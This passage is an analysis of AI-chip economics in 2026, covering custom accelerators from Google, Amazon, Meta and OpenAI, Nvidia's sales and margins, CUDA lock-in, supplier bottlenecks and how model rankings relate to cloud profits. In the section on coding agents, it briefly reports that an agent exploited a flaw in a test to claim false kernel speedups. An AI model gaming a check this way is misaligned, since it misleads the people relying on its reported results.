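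**Meta** published a plan in March 2026 for four generations of its MTIA chip within about two years. The MTIA 300 was already in use for training recommendation models. Meta intends the other three mainly for running generative AI models. The MTIA 400 had finished testing, and Meta scheduled the 450 and 500 for 2027. In April, Meta extended its partnership with Broadcom to 2029, with an initial commitment of more than a gigawatt of chips.

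Meta still depends on outside chip suppliers for its largest models. The Information reported in February that Meta had signed a multi-year deal worth billions of dollars to rent TPUs from Google. The deal gave Meta a second supplier for work its own chips could not yet do, and gave Google a chance to earn money from a competitor in both advertising and AI.

**OpenAI's** chip with Broadcom, Jalapeño, is for inference only, so even if it works well, OpenAI will need other companies' accelerators for training. It has arranged to use chips from Nvidia, AMD and Amazon. Jalapeño's first large deployment will be OpenAI's first experience of running its own hardware at scale, which Google has done since 2015.

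Anthropic has gone further than any other lab in buying custom chips without designing one. In April 2026 it agreed with Google and Broadcom on several more gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Broadcom said its part was about 3.5 gigawatts and told investors that Anthropic's use of it depended on the lab's continued commercial success. Days later, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering its own chips but had not settled on a design or assembled a dedicated team. Anthropic probably spends enough on computing to recover the cost of designing a chip. But a chip started in 2026 probably wouldn't reach large volumes before 2028, so it can't replace the contracts Anthropic has just signed.

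### Outside comparisons of price and speed

Independent comparisons are scarce, and the two best known, both from November 2025, point in opposite directions. Neither covers the eighth-generation TPUs.

SemiAnalysis added up the costs of chips, networks, buildings and power, and estimated that an hour on Google's Ironwood chip cost Google about 44% less than an hour on Nvidia's GB200, a system built around Blackwell GPUs. An outside customer, whose price includes Google's profit, could save about 30%. The two chips have similar peak speeds, so a customer who reached the same share of the peak on both would also save about 30% on each piece of work. These figures come from a financial model that used estimated prices and did not measure any running software.

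Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, did measure chips running a model. It served Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with the open-source program vLLM and required 30 tokens a second for each user. At public rental prices, a million tokens cost $1.06 on Nvidia's H100, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $5.13 on Trillium, the TPU before Ironwood, which made Trillium almost five times as expensive as the H100.

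Both results can be right because they describe different buyers. Artificial Analysis tested Trillium, an older chip with only 32 GB of memory. It also paid list prices and used public software, which people had tuned much more for Nvidia's GPUs. A lab like Anthropic writes its own kernels and negotiates a discount, so SemiAnalysis's estimate fits it better. The Artificial Analysis result is more relevant to a start-up that downloads an open model.

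The speed a customer requires can also reverse the ranking. In a hypothetical comparison, chip A rents for $2 an hour and chip B, which has faster memory, rents for $4.

| | Chip A ($2 an hour) | Chip B ($4 an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Large batches, slow answers | 1,000 tokens a second | 1,500 tokens a second |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.56 | $0.74 |
| Small batches, fast answers | 250 tokens a second | 900 tokens a second |
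| Cost per million tokens | $2.22 | $1.23 |

Chip A is cheaper for processing a company's archive overnight, and chip B is cheaper for running a voice assistant. A seller can truthfully advertise either result, so a single figure for "inference per dollar" means little unless the model, text length and response time are also given.

Training results are steadier in some respects. One program runs for weeks on the same chips, so engineers can spend months tuning it, and nobody is waiting for each token. But they depend more on the network and on breakdowns. Google's target is for the 8t to spend over 97% of its time on useful work. If a rival system with chips of the same speed managed 90%, Google's would finish about 8% more work. Outsiders have no comparable measurements from other companies' largest training runs.

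Google compared its new TPUs only with its previous one. Nvidia's competing GPU, Rubin, has a memory bandwidth of 22 TB a second, more than two and a half times the 8i's. The 8i could still be the better purchase if it costs much less and uses less power, but no outside test has yet compared the two. Google also offers Rubin systems in its cloud, so it evidently expects some customers to want them.

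### Selling a chip or keeping it

Alphabet has been fairly open about who gets its scarce computing first. Asked in April how he divided it, Pichai said he started with what Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, needed to develop leading models, then turned to long-range plans for Search, YouTube and the cloud. Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) summarises a similar answer about TPUs in July, when Alphabet said it supplies its most advanced AI work first and then balances internal and outside demand.

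These choices have a cost, because Google was placing its own chips in other companies' buildings while it was short of capacity for its cloud customers. Alphabet said its first-quarter cloud revenue would have been higher if it had been able to meet demand. By July it was also renting capacity from other companies, such as SpaceX, to serve large customers, although this was expensive in the short run.

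Selling TPUs makes sense if Google is sometimes short of something other than chips. Suppose a TPU costs $15,000 to make and sells for $25,000, a profit of $10,000. If Google instead rents it out at $2 an hour and keeps it busy 80% of the time for four years, it takes in about $56,000. After subtracting the cost of the chip and $16,000 for power, buildings and staff, Google keeps $25,000. When chips are the bottleneck, selling one earns Google $15,000 less than renting it out. But a chip without a powered building earns no rent, so selling it adds $10,000 in profit. Vahdat wrote in April that power, and not only the supply of chips, was limiting data centres. A buyer who provides a building and electricity removes that limit, though the chip still uses some of Google's allotment of TSMC's manufacturing capacity.

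In the same example, profit is about 45% of revenue on rentals and 40% on hardware sales, so adding sales lowers the average margin even when total profit rises. According to Statementdog's summary, Alphabet expected TPU sales to put pressure on the cloud division's margin in the short term. That pressure was not yet visible in the third quarter, when the division's operating margin was about 36%, up from 33% in the first.

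Google also gains from outside customers in ways that do not appear in its cloud accounts. Pichai told investors that the sales bring economies of scale and help Google invest in the next generation of chips. More programmers learn to write for TPUs, and Google can use what it learns from customers' programs to improve the next design. Amazon (2026) says it designs its chips using data from its own and its customers' real workloads instead of benchmarks. A company that ran only its own models would learn much less about what other models need from a chip.

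But selling chips to outsiders can lead a company to design them less around its own needs. In April, Vahdat praised the decision to run both new TPUs with Google's own main processor, Axion, because Google could then optimise the whole system. Seven months later, Google announced that the 8tx would use AMD's processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Many companies' existing software runs on AMD's type of processor, so the change probably makes the 8tx easier to sell but loses some of the integration Vahdat had praised.

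Whether Google should sell TPUs to its competitors is a harder question. Anthropic can use them to train a model that takes customers from Gemini. But when GPUs and Trainium chips are plentiful, refusing to sell would just send Anthropic's money to Nvidia or Amazon. During a shortage, refusing might slow a competitor down, so it is most tempting when chips are scarcest. Google has so far chosen to sell, and its stake in Anthropic gives it a share of what the lab earns.

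Selling the hardware outright also addresses Anthropic's fear that its cloud suppliers will put their own needs first. Once a TPU system is in a customer's building, Google can't reassign it to Gemini. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the customer has bought the right to make the decisions the contract leaves open. The customer still depends on Google for compiler updates and the next generation of chips, so ownership reduces the risk of a hold-up but doesn't eliminate it.

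Amazon has less of a conflict over supplying rivals because its own models matter less to its business, but it already has more buyers than it can supply. Amazon says that two large customers asked to buy all of its Graviton capacity for 2026 and that it could not agree. Trainium is also heavily booked, so sending chips to other companies' data centres now would mean turning away customers from its own. Waiting until late 2027 gives Amazon time to increase production, but Google will have a head start of well over a year with customers who want custom chips on their own premises.

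## 2026: the dependence that remains

By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's sales to the cloud companies had not shrunk and its prices had not fallen. At least one of these should have happened if custom chips had freed those companies from Nvidia. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, about twice as much as a year earlier. Google has come closest to independence, since it trains and runs Gemini on TPUs, but it still buys GPUs for its cloud customers.

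### Record sales and a falling margin

Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's revenue. Hyperscalers paid $60.1 billion of that and other customers $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. The other customers include neoclouds, ordinary businesses, government-backed projects and AI labs building their own data centres.

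| | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue | $51.2 billion | $89.0 billion | $107.6 billion |
| From hyperscalers | about $35.1 billion | $48.7 billion | $60.1 billion |
| From other customers | about $16.1 billion | $40.3 billion | $47.5 billion |
| Hyperscalers' share | 69% | 55% | 56% |
| Gross margin, whole company | 73.4% | 75.0% | 74.8% |

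The 2025 split is calculated from growth rates Nvidia published a year later, and the July split comes from S&P Global (2026). Over the year, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers rose by about 71%, while its sales to everyone else nearly tripled. This is roughly what one would expect if hyperscalers were replacing some GPUs with their own chips.

Two facts weaken that reading. In the latest quarter, sales to hyperscalers grew faster (23%) than sales to other customers (18%). Hyperscalers also rent GPUs from neoclouds when they can't build fast enough, and Nvidia counts those chips as sales to neoclouds. On the August call, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, named these rentals as one cause of neocloud growth (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026).

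Nvidia expects its gross margin to drop to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027 (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, 2026). Kress had warned of this in August and blamed memory prices, which had risen more than Nvidia expected and were still rising. She expected the margin to recover only to 72–73% in the following fiscal year, once Nvidia's own price increases took effect.

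Nvidia's margin can fall even if its profit on each chip stays the same. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, the margin is 75%. If memory then adds $5 to the cost and Nvidia raises the price by $5, it still earns $75, but the margin falls to 71.4%. In the January quarter, Nvidia will have to absorb some of the added memory cost because its higher prices come later. Customers have already heard of increases above 15% for some AI servers, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*. A supplier under serious pressure from custom chips would be unlikely to raise its prices, so the falling margin mostly reflects memory makers' bargaining power.

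### How both can grow at once

Custom chips can gain market share while Nvidia's sales double, provided the whole market grows fast enough. If customers spend $85 billion on Nvidia's products and $15 billion on alternatives one year, then $175 billion and $45 billion the next, Nvidia's sales more than double but its share falls from 85% to about 80%.

Nvidia also can't make enough GPUs to meet demand. In August Kress said that customers' forecasts would let Nvidia double its revenue again in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, but that it could supply only enough for 70% growth. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reported that the company raised this growth forecast to 75% in November. While Nvidia can sell every GPU it can make, a new Trainium chip takes no sales from it, because the chip serves demand that Nvidia could not have met. Sales therefore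 don't yet show whether customers would choose custom chips if GPUs were readily available, and Kress expected supply to remain the bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028.

The shortage also makes a custom chip less useful in bargaining with Nvidia. Cailian Press's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) reports that Nvidia said on the November call that it charged customers uniform prices and allocated chips based on whose sites and financing were ready. If that is accurate, a hyperscaler with a good chip of its own pays the same as a neocloud without one. The hyperscaler could still get other concessions, such as more time to pay. In August Kress said that some large, creditworthy buyers were getting longer payment terms, and Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, calculated that the average wait for payment had risen from 45 days to 60. At an interest rate of 5%, fifteen extra days are worth about 0.2%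 of the price. A hyperscaler would need much larger concessions to recover the cost of designing a chip.

### Three different market shares

Estimates of Nvidia's market share vary widely, partly because they measure different things. A hypothetical fleet has 60 Nvidia GPUs at $30,000 each and 40 custom chips at $12,000 each, and each custom chip does 60% as much work as a GPU. The GPUs make up 60% of the chips, 71% of the computing power and 79% of the spending. Cloud companies don't pay Nvidia's margin on their own chips, so those chips make up a smaller share of spending than of computing power.

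| Share of | Estimate for Nvidia | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | About 82%, around the start of 2026 | Data-centre revenue of Nvidia and AMD, and AI revenue of Broadcom, added together |
| Units | Somewhat under 70% for 2026 | TrendForce's January forecast of AI server shipments |
| Computing power | A little over 60% of chips sold by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI's conversion of each chip to an equivalent number of H100s |

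The spending estimate uses $62.3 billion for Nvidia, $8.4 billion for Broadcom and $5.4 billion for AMD, in quarters that ended between late December and early February. It includes networking equipment and AMD's ordinary server processors but leaves out the firms that help Amazon make Trainium. Akimitsu's figure of about 86% for the leading accelerator firm is close to this estimate.

TrendForce expected 69.7% of AI servers in 2026 to use GPUs and 27.8% to use custom chips. The GPU figure includes AMD's chips, so Nvidia's share must be lower. Servers also hold different numbers of accelerators, so these percentages are only a rough guide to each type's share of chips.

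Epoch's estimate is the most relevant to what AI companies can do with their hardware, but also the least certain. Epoch infers Nvidia's volumes from revenue and estimated prices, and relies on analysts and supply-chain reports for custom chips. It compares peak speeds, although chips may run well below their peak in practice. The estimate covers chips sold over several years, so a recent change in buying would show up slowly. Even with wide errors, custom chips clearly do a much larger share of the world's AI computing than their share of spending would suggest.

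### Why clouds still offer GPUs

Amazon has one of the most developed custom-chip programmes, but in August it also agreed to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by the middle of 2028. It uses both kinds of chip because it sells computing in two ways. Customers of Bedrock, its service for using ready-made models, pay for answers and have no reason to care which chip produced them. Most of Bedrock runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to *Why Alphabet and Amazon Will Always Need Nvidia* (Sirois, 2026). Customers who rent whole machines bring their own programs, many of which need Nvidia's CUDA software.

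A cloud company that refused to offer GPUs would lose other business along with the GPU rent. A customer that spends $10 million a year on GPUs and $5 million on accompanying storage and databases may move all $15 million to a competitor. Customers have plenty of competitors to choose from, including the neoclouds Nvidia supplies, which Kress expected to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier.

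GPUs are also a safer asset for their owner, because more customers know how to use them. According to Cailian Press's account of the November call, Nvidia said customers were renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. The shortage explains much of that increase and has also helped custom chips, but lenders can see a large resale market for GPUs and only a small one for the alternatives.

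CEPA, a policy institute, published an argument that in-house chips will complement Nvidia's because cloud providers use them to cut costs and gain bargaining power. This describes Microsoft and Meta well, but Google less well, because Google could probably keep its own products running without new GPUs.

### What still ties programmers to CUDA

CUDA's hold began with researchers who wrote directly for Nvidia's cards, but most AI programmers now work in PyTorch and never write a kernel. TorchTPU and TorchNeuron let ordinary PyTorch programs run on TPUs and Trainium. The remaining difficulty is speed, because the most heavily used parts of a large model need kernels tuned for each chip. Programmers write these in Google's Pallas language for TPUs and Amazon's NKI for Trainium.

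A portable compiler is meant to produce fast kernels for several chips from one piece of code. The best known is Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021. A programmer describes how to process a block of data, and Triton divides the work among the GPU's threads. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025), by Ringlein and colleagues at IBM, describes using it to write the attention routine, in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. The first generic version reached only 19.7% of the speed of the best existing kernel, but redesign and tuning raised that to 105.9%, and the same code also performed well on AMD's GPUs. So portable code can be fast, but the fivefold gain came from experts. Triton also helps much less with a move to a TPU, whose large systolic arrays work very differently from a GPU's threads.

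AI coding agents could reduce the need for those experts. The published tests mostly cover single kernels, and their results are mixed.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) | Whether models could write fast, correct GPU kernels for 250 PyTorch tasks | The best models matched PyTorch's own speed in under 20% of cases |
| *CASS* (Heakl and colleagues, 2025) | Models trained to translate CUDA for AMD's GPUs | 95% of translations from source code were correct, but only 37.5% from low-level assembly code |
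| *MultiKernelBench* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) | Seven models on 285 tasks for Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei chips | Models did poorly on platforms with few examples in their training data |
| *AccelOpt* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) | An agent that repeatedly rewrote Trainium kernels and kept notes on what had worked | Average speed on Trainium2 rose from 45% to 59% of the hardware's peak |

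The CASS result is good partly because AMD designed its programming language to resemble CUDA, which makes translation easy. The MultiKernelBench result is more worrying for Google and Amazon. Models learn from public code, and far more of it exists for CUDA, so AI coding tools could at first have strengthened Nvidia's lead. AccelOpt suggests a way around this, since an agent that can run its code and measure the speed can learn what published examples leave out.

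Speed measurements can also mislead. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its agent had made kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers found that the agent had exploited a flaw in the test, and Sakana admitted it. A company moving a real model would have to check for false speedups as well as for the small numerical differences that took Anthropic weeks to track down on TPUs.

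Coding models have improved a lot since these tests, so current agents should do considerably better. But none of the four studies measured the full cost of moving a working product, including the engineers' time and the months of checking. In the earlier example, a lab had to move $500 million of work a year to another chip before the savings covered its extra engineers. If agents halved the engineering cost, $250 million would be enough, and custom chips would make sense for many more customers, though agents also make it cheaper to tune programs for Nvidia's next GPU.

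### The suppliers behind a custom chip

A cloud company that designs its own accelerator takes over one stage of the supply chain and deals more directly with the firms that supply that stage.

| What it needs | If it buys Nvidia's GPUs | If it designs its own chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Its own team, usually with Broadcom, Marvell or MediaTek |
| Manufacturing and packaging | TSMC, through Nvidia's orders | TSMC, through its own or its partner's orders |
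| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, through Nvidia's contracts | The same three companies |
| Software | Nvidia | Its own team |
| Electricity | Local grid or its own generators | The same |

Every company in this business still depends on TSMC as a supplier. Amazon's Andy Jassy said in October that all advanced chips come from one foundry and that "everybody gets an allocation" (Sirois). *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links TSMC's capacity to Amazon's decision to start selling its chips.

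Rival chip designs therefore compete for capacity in the same factories. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2026, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%. Broadcom's share was mainly for Google's TPUs and Meta's chips. If TSMC gives Google more of a fixed supply, other customers get less, and total computing power may hardly increase. TSMC benefits because strong demand from several customers makes it less dependent on Nvidia. Its operating margin was 54% in the last quarter of 2025.

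Memory has become a bigger constraint since the shortage of 2023, when packaging was the main limit. Samsung and Micron now compete with SK Hynix in high-bandwidth memory, but demand exceeds what the three can supply, and SK Hynix's operating margin was 58% in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's commitments to buy memory had reached $160 billion by July, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

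Higher memory prices can raise the cost of custom chips more than the cost of GPUs for the same work. In the earlier example, a cloud company saved $10,000 by replacing a $30,000 GPU with 1.67 custom chips, each doing 60% as much work. If memory adds $2,000 to the price of each GPU and each custom chip, the GPU costs $32,000 and the 1.67 custom chips cost $23,300, so the saving falls to about $8,700. The saving stays at $10,000 only if each custom chip needs just 60% as much memory as the GPU. Google's TPU 8i has 50% more memory than its predecessor, so its cost is more sensitive to memory prices.

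Broadcom can gain the same kind of power over its customers that Nvidia has. It helps design their chips and often orders the finished parts from TSMC. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all depend on chips supplied through it. Google can't easily take a half-finished layout to another company, because the layout contains Broadcom's own circuits. That gives Broadcom some of the hold-up power that Google wanted to escape. In April 2026 the two companies signed a long-term agreement to develop future TPUs, and Broadcom also agreed to supply networking parts until as late as 2031.

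Broadcom earned a gross margin of about 68% across its semiconductor business in late 2025. It does not publish the margin on custom accelerators, but it has told investors that growth in AI sales lowers its average. If that margin were 50%, for illustration, a customer would pay $2 for each dollar of production cost, compared with about $4 for Nvidia's products. So replacing Nvidia with Broadcom saves money, but the customer still depends on an outside supplier. Google has brought in Taiwan's MediaTek as another design partner, and Amazon's Annapurna team does more of the design work itself.

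**Electric power** limits GPUs and custom chips alike. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost about $530 million at 6 cents each. Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue from a gigawatt of its newest systems at $40 billion, so electricity is a small part of the total cost. It matters because it is scarce. On a site that can't get more power, a chip that does 10% more work per watt lets the owner sell 10% more computing, which is worth far more than a lower electricity bill. A cheap custom chip that wastes power could then be the more expensive choice. But C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that cloud companies regarded TSMC's silicon as a tighter bottleneck than power. Which limit comes first probably varies by site.

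### Nvidia's own vertical integration

Nvidia has responded to integrated customers by moving into more stages. It sells complete racks with its own main processors, GPUs, switches and cables, and has added fast inference chips based on Groq's technology. Its possible revenue from a gigawatt of capacity has risen from about $18 billion with the Hopper generation to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that cloud companies must now compare a custom chip with a working system. The chip's owner must therefore match Nvidia's networking, cooling and software as well as its processor.

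Nvidia's Vera Rubin brought in almost $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that hyperscalers had it in service in about a month, half the time its predecessor took. Nvidia has also extended its partnership with MediaTek so that customers can connect custom accelerators to Nvidia's racks through NVLink.

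Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. Its results so far this fiscal year and its forecast for the last quarter add up to about $424 billion in revenue, so 75% growth would bring in about $740 billion in fiscal 2028. At a 72.5% margin, producing that much would cost about $204 billion, so the commitments equal nearly two years of production at that rate. They protect Nvidia's customers from shortages but can also leave less capacity and memory for rival designs. If demand fell, Nvidia would be stuck with purchases it could not use, whereas a cloud company that rents out its chips would have to worry about a smaller order book.

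Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Much of the money on the customers' side supports AI labs and neoclouds that could not borrow enough alone:

- By August Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs. Tunguz counted $101 billion of shares in AI start-ups and neoclouds altogether.
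- For some neoclouds, Nvidia promises to pay for part of a data centre's capacity if nobody else does. In return it gets a share of rental income above an agreed level.
- At a site in Portsmouth, Ohio, Nvidia has secured land, buildings and 4.25 gigawatts of power for OpenAI. GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* puts the credit support tied to the campus at up to $105 billion.

The Ohio project is the clearest case of Nvidia using a scarce complementary asset to protect its chips, because the site is allowed to host only Nvidia's computing. OpenAI can't install its own Jalapeño chips there, however well they work. If the site outlasted several generations of GPUs, Nvidia would also keep it and could sell new GPUs for the same buildings.

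This support makes Nvidia's growth weaker evidence of what customers would buy with their own money. Kress expected labs that need Nvidia's backing to account for roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028, or about $185 billion if the revenue forecast is right. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia's investments in private companies equalled only 8% of its revenue. Kress acknowledged that some people would call the arrangements circular financing, but said Nvidia could move the chips to other customers if a lab failed. That is a good answer while every GPU is in use, but it would be much less convincing in a slump, when several labs might fail together and GPU rents would be falling.

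In September 2026 Nvidia signed an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main site for publishing and downloading open models, which more than 18 million developers use. Hugging Face also maintains software that adapts models to Trainium and TPUs, so Nvidia would own one of the tools that help developers switch away from its chips. Anyone can copy the open-source code and continue developing it elsewhere, which limits the harm Nvidia could do. But Nvidia could still decide which chips Hugging Face's engineers support first, and that kind of head start helped CUDA spread.

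### The loss of Nvidia's chief executive

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips, but they still depend on suppliers they don't control. They continue to buy Nvidia's GPUs, partly because many of their cloud customers use software built for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Their own chips also rely on outside manufacturing. TSMC makes Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia, as well as Nvidia's most advanced GPUs, so a disruption at TSMC would affect both their in-house chips and the main alternative.

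The matter bears on customers' supply through its connection with China. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*, writes that the New York Times had reported that American intelligence suspected a businesswoman with whom Huang had a relationship of spying for China, which Beijing denies. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, the board had said four days before the resignation that it would investigate the relationship. The investigation was still under way on November 17, when Jones declined to discuss it. The board has also set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Nvidia's forecast already assumes no sales of data-centre computing to China, so tighter export rules there would barely reduce its planned revenue.

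The October quarter ended before Huang left, so its results can't show how Nvidia performs under someone else. Kress said that customers and suppliers fully supported the company and that its supply agreements ran to the end of the decade. Nvidia has also fixed its product plans through Feynman, a GPU generation due in 2028. A cloud company that buys GPUs therefore has little reason to expect an interruption in the next two years. Later generations are harder to judge, since Huang's successor will have to choose them. A custom chip started now would reach the market at about the same time as those generations.

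## 2026: profits compared with model rankings

If owning chips, data centres and access to customers matters more than having the best model, a company's profits should hold up while its models are behind. Google came close to testing this in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh among AI labs in early September, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and two Chinese companies. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the quarter that ended that month. But Anthropic, which had no chips of its own and rented most of its computing, grew much faster.

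### How long a model stays first

Artificial Analysis combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and office work into one score, its Intelligence Index. At least nine models ranked first on the index between January and November.

| Date in 2026 | Model in first place | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |
| February 19 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google |
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI |
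| June 10 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic |
| October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google |
| November 17 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |

These are the dates the reports were published, and some models had taken the lead earlier. For instance, ifanr's *刚刚，Claude Fable 5.2 登顶世界第一，一夜斩杀 Opus 5.5* (2026) already ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on November 10.

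Most of the leads were small. In January the top three models scored 50, 49 and 48 (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*). Google took a four-point lead in February (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, 2026), but by April it was in a three-way tie, which OpenAI then broke with a three-point lead (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model*, 2026). Google released no new model above its smaller Flash class for more than seven months, until Gemini 4 Argon put it back among the top three labs at the end of September (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

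Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Google's model 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. Google had opened the model only to selected users, and it stayed first for less than two weeks. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis listed both models one point higher, a change as large as the gap between them. Epoch AI found that on its own, different index, GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

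A lab can stay ahead for longer than any of its models. Anthropic ranked first on every date in the table from June 10 to October 27, with four different models. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for part of June, but Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 one point ahead of OpenAI's best model. A customer who chose Anthropic in June could have stayed at or near the top all summer by moving to its new releases. If customers pay for that kind of record, how briefly each model leads is a poor guide to who will profit.

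Few customers need the top model for everything, though, and it is expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a score of 65 and an average cost of $26.54 for each task in the index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at roughly a dollar a task, about 15% of the cost of the older GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 therefore costs nearly 30 times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol for eight more points. The model with the best average is also not the best at every job. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index in October, six models each came first on at least one of its nine tests.

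### Jassy's forecast of six to eight models

On Amazon's October earnings call, Andy Jassy predicted that within two to three years, six to eight models could handle at least 95% of workloads, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). He expected customers to choose among them by cost, speed or a particular strength, and many to use several in one application. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, already sells a coding assistant that divides work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Artificial Analysis found that the assistant scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 at half the cost per task.

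Amazon has a strong interest in Jassy being right. Its Bedrock service sells other companies' models, and in the third quarter it added new ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot, SpaceXAI and Z.ai, according to Amazon (2026). Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier. If the models are nearly interchangeable, Amazon can earn money from whichever one the customer picks and loses little from the weakness of its own. But a lab that pulls far ahead can sell directly or demand a larger share of Bedrock's revenue.

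Jassy's historical example only partly supports the forecast. He recalled that people once expected Google's TensorFlow to dominate AI programming, and that PyTorch is now much bigger. The example shows that an early leader can lose, but most researchers then settled on PyTorch rather than spreading across six or eight frameworks.

The remaining 5% of workloads might also be worth a great deal. If customers pay 20 times as much for a difficult task, such as designing a drug or finding a fault in a large program, as for an ordinary one, 5% of the tasks account for 51% of the spending. Some evidence suggests that models differ most on difficult tasks. When Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

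### The third-quarter accounts

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, taxes and gains on investments. It excludes changes in the value of the cloud companies' stakes in AI labs, which makes it a better guide here than net income.

| Business and period | Revenue | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), July–September 2026 | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 39% |
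| Google Cloud, July–September 2026 | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division, October–December 2025 | $32.9 billion | $13.9 billion | 42% |
| OpenAI, January–June 2025 | $4.3 billion | −$7.8 billion | −181% |

The Google figures come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Fortune reported Anthropic's figures from a securities filing, and The Information reported OpenAI's. The last two rows are too old for a close comparison, but they fit the pattern in which the owners of data centres made large profits and the labs renting from them did not.

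Google Cloud's margin rose from 24% to 36% in a year, while Google's models fell from near the top of the rankings to seventh place and then recovered. The margin rose partly because Google sells TPU systems and rents computing to Anthropic, whose models had overtaken Google's own.

Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and a $567 million loss in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. This is the best evidence in the accounts for the value of owning capacity. Anthropic had excellent models and plenty of customers, but it lost money because it had to find machines at short notice during a shortage.

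The comparison still puts the labs at a disadvantage. Anthropic's costs include research and training for models it has not yet sold, which took most of its computing budget in the first half of the year. Google Cloud's costs exclude the shared cost of developing Alphabet's general AI models. Alphabet's two main divisions, Google Services and Google Cloud, earned a combined operating profit of $50.3 billion, but the company as a whole earned $40.6 billion. The difference of about $9.7 billion is the net loss from everything else, including that model development, head-office costs and ventures such as driverless cars. If Alphabet charged half of that loss to Google Cloud, the division's margin would fall from 36% to about 20%, though it would still be much more profitable than Anthropic.

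### The cost of renting from a neocloud

Jassy said that, for a cloud provider, using neoclouds was "about 3,500 basis points worse in operating margin" than leasing data centres long-term (a difference of about 35 percentage points). A provider that keeps $39 of each $100 in revenue as operating profit when it runs its own machines in leased buildings would keep only about $4 if it resold a neocloud's capacity.

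Amazon did not publish the calculation behind the figure. Its direction is believable, because a neocloud's rent has to cover its own profit, its interest payments and Nvidia's margin. Anthropic's trouble with short-term contracts also supports it. But the figure is a poor measure of what vertical integration is worth, for several reasons.

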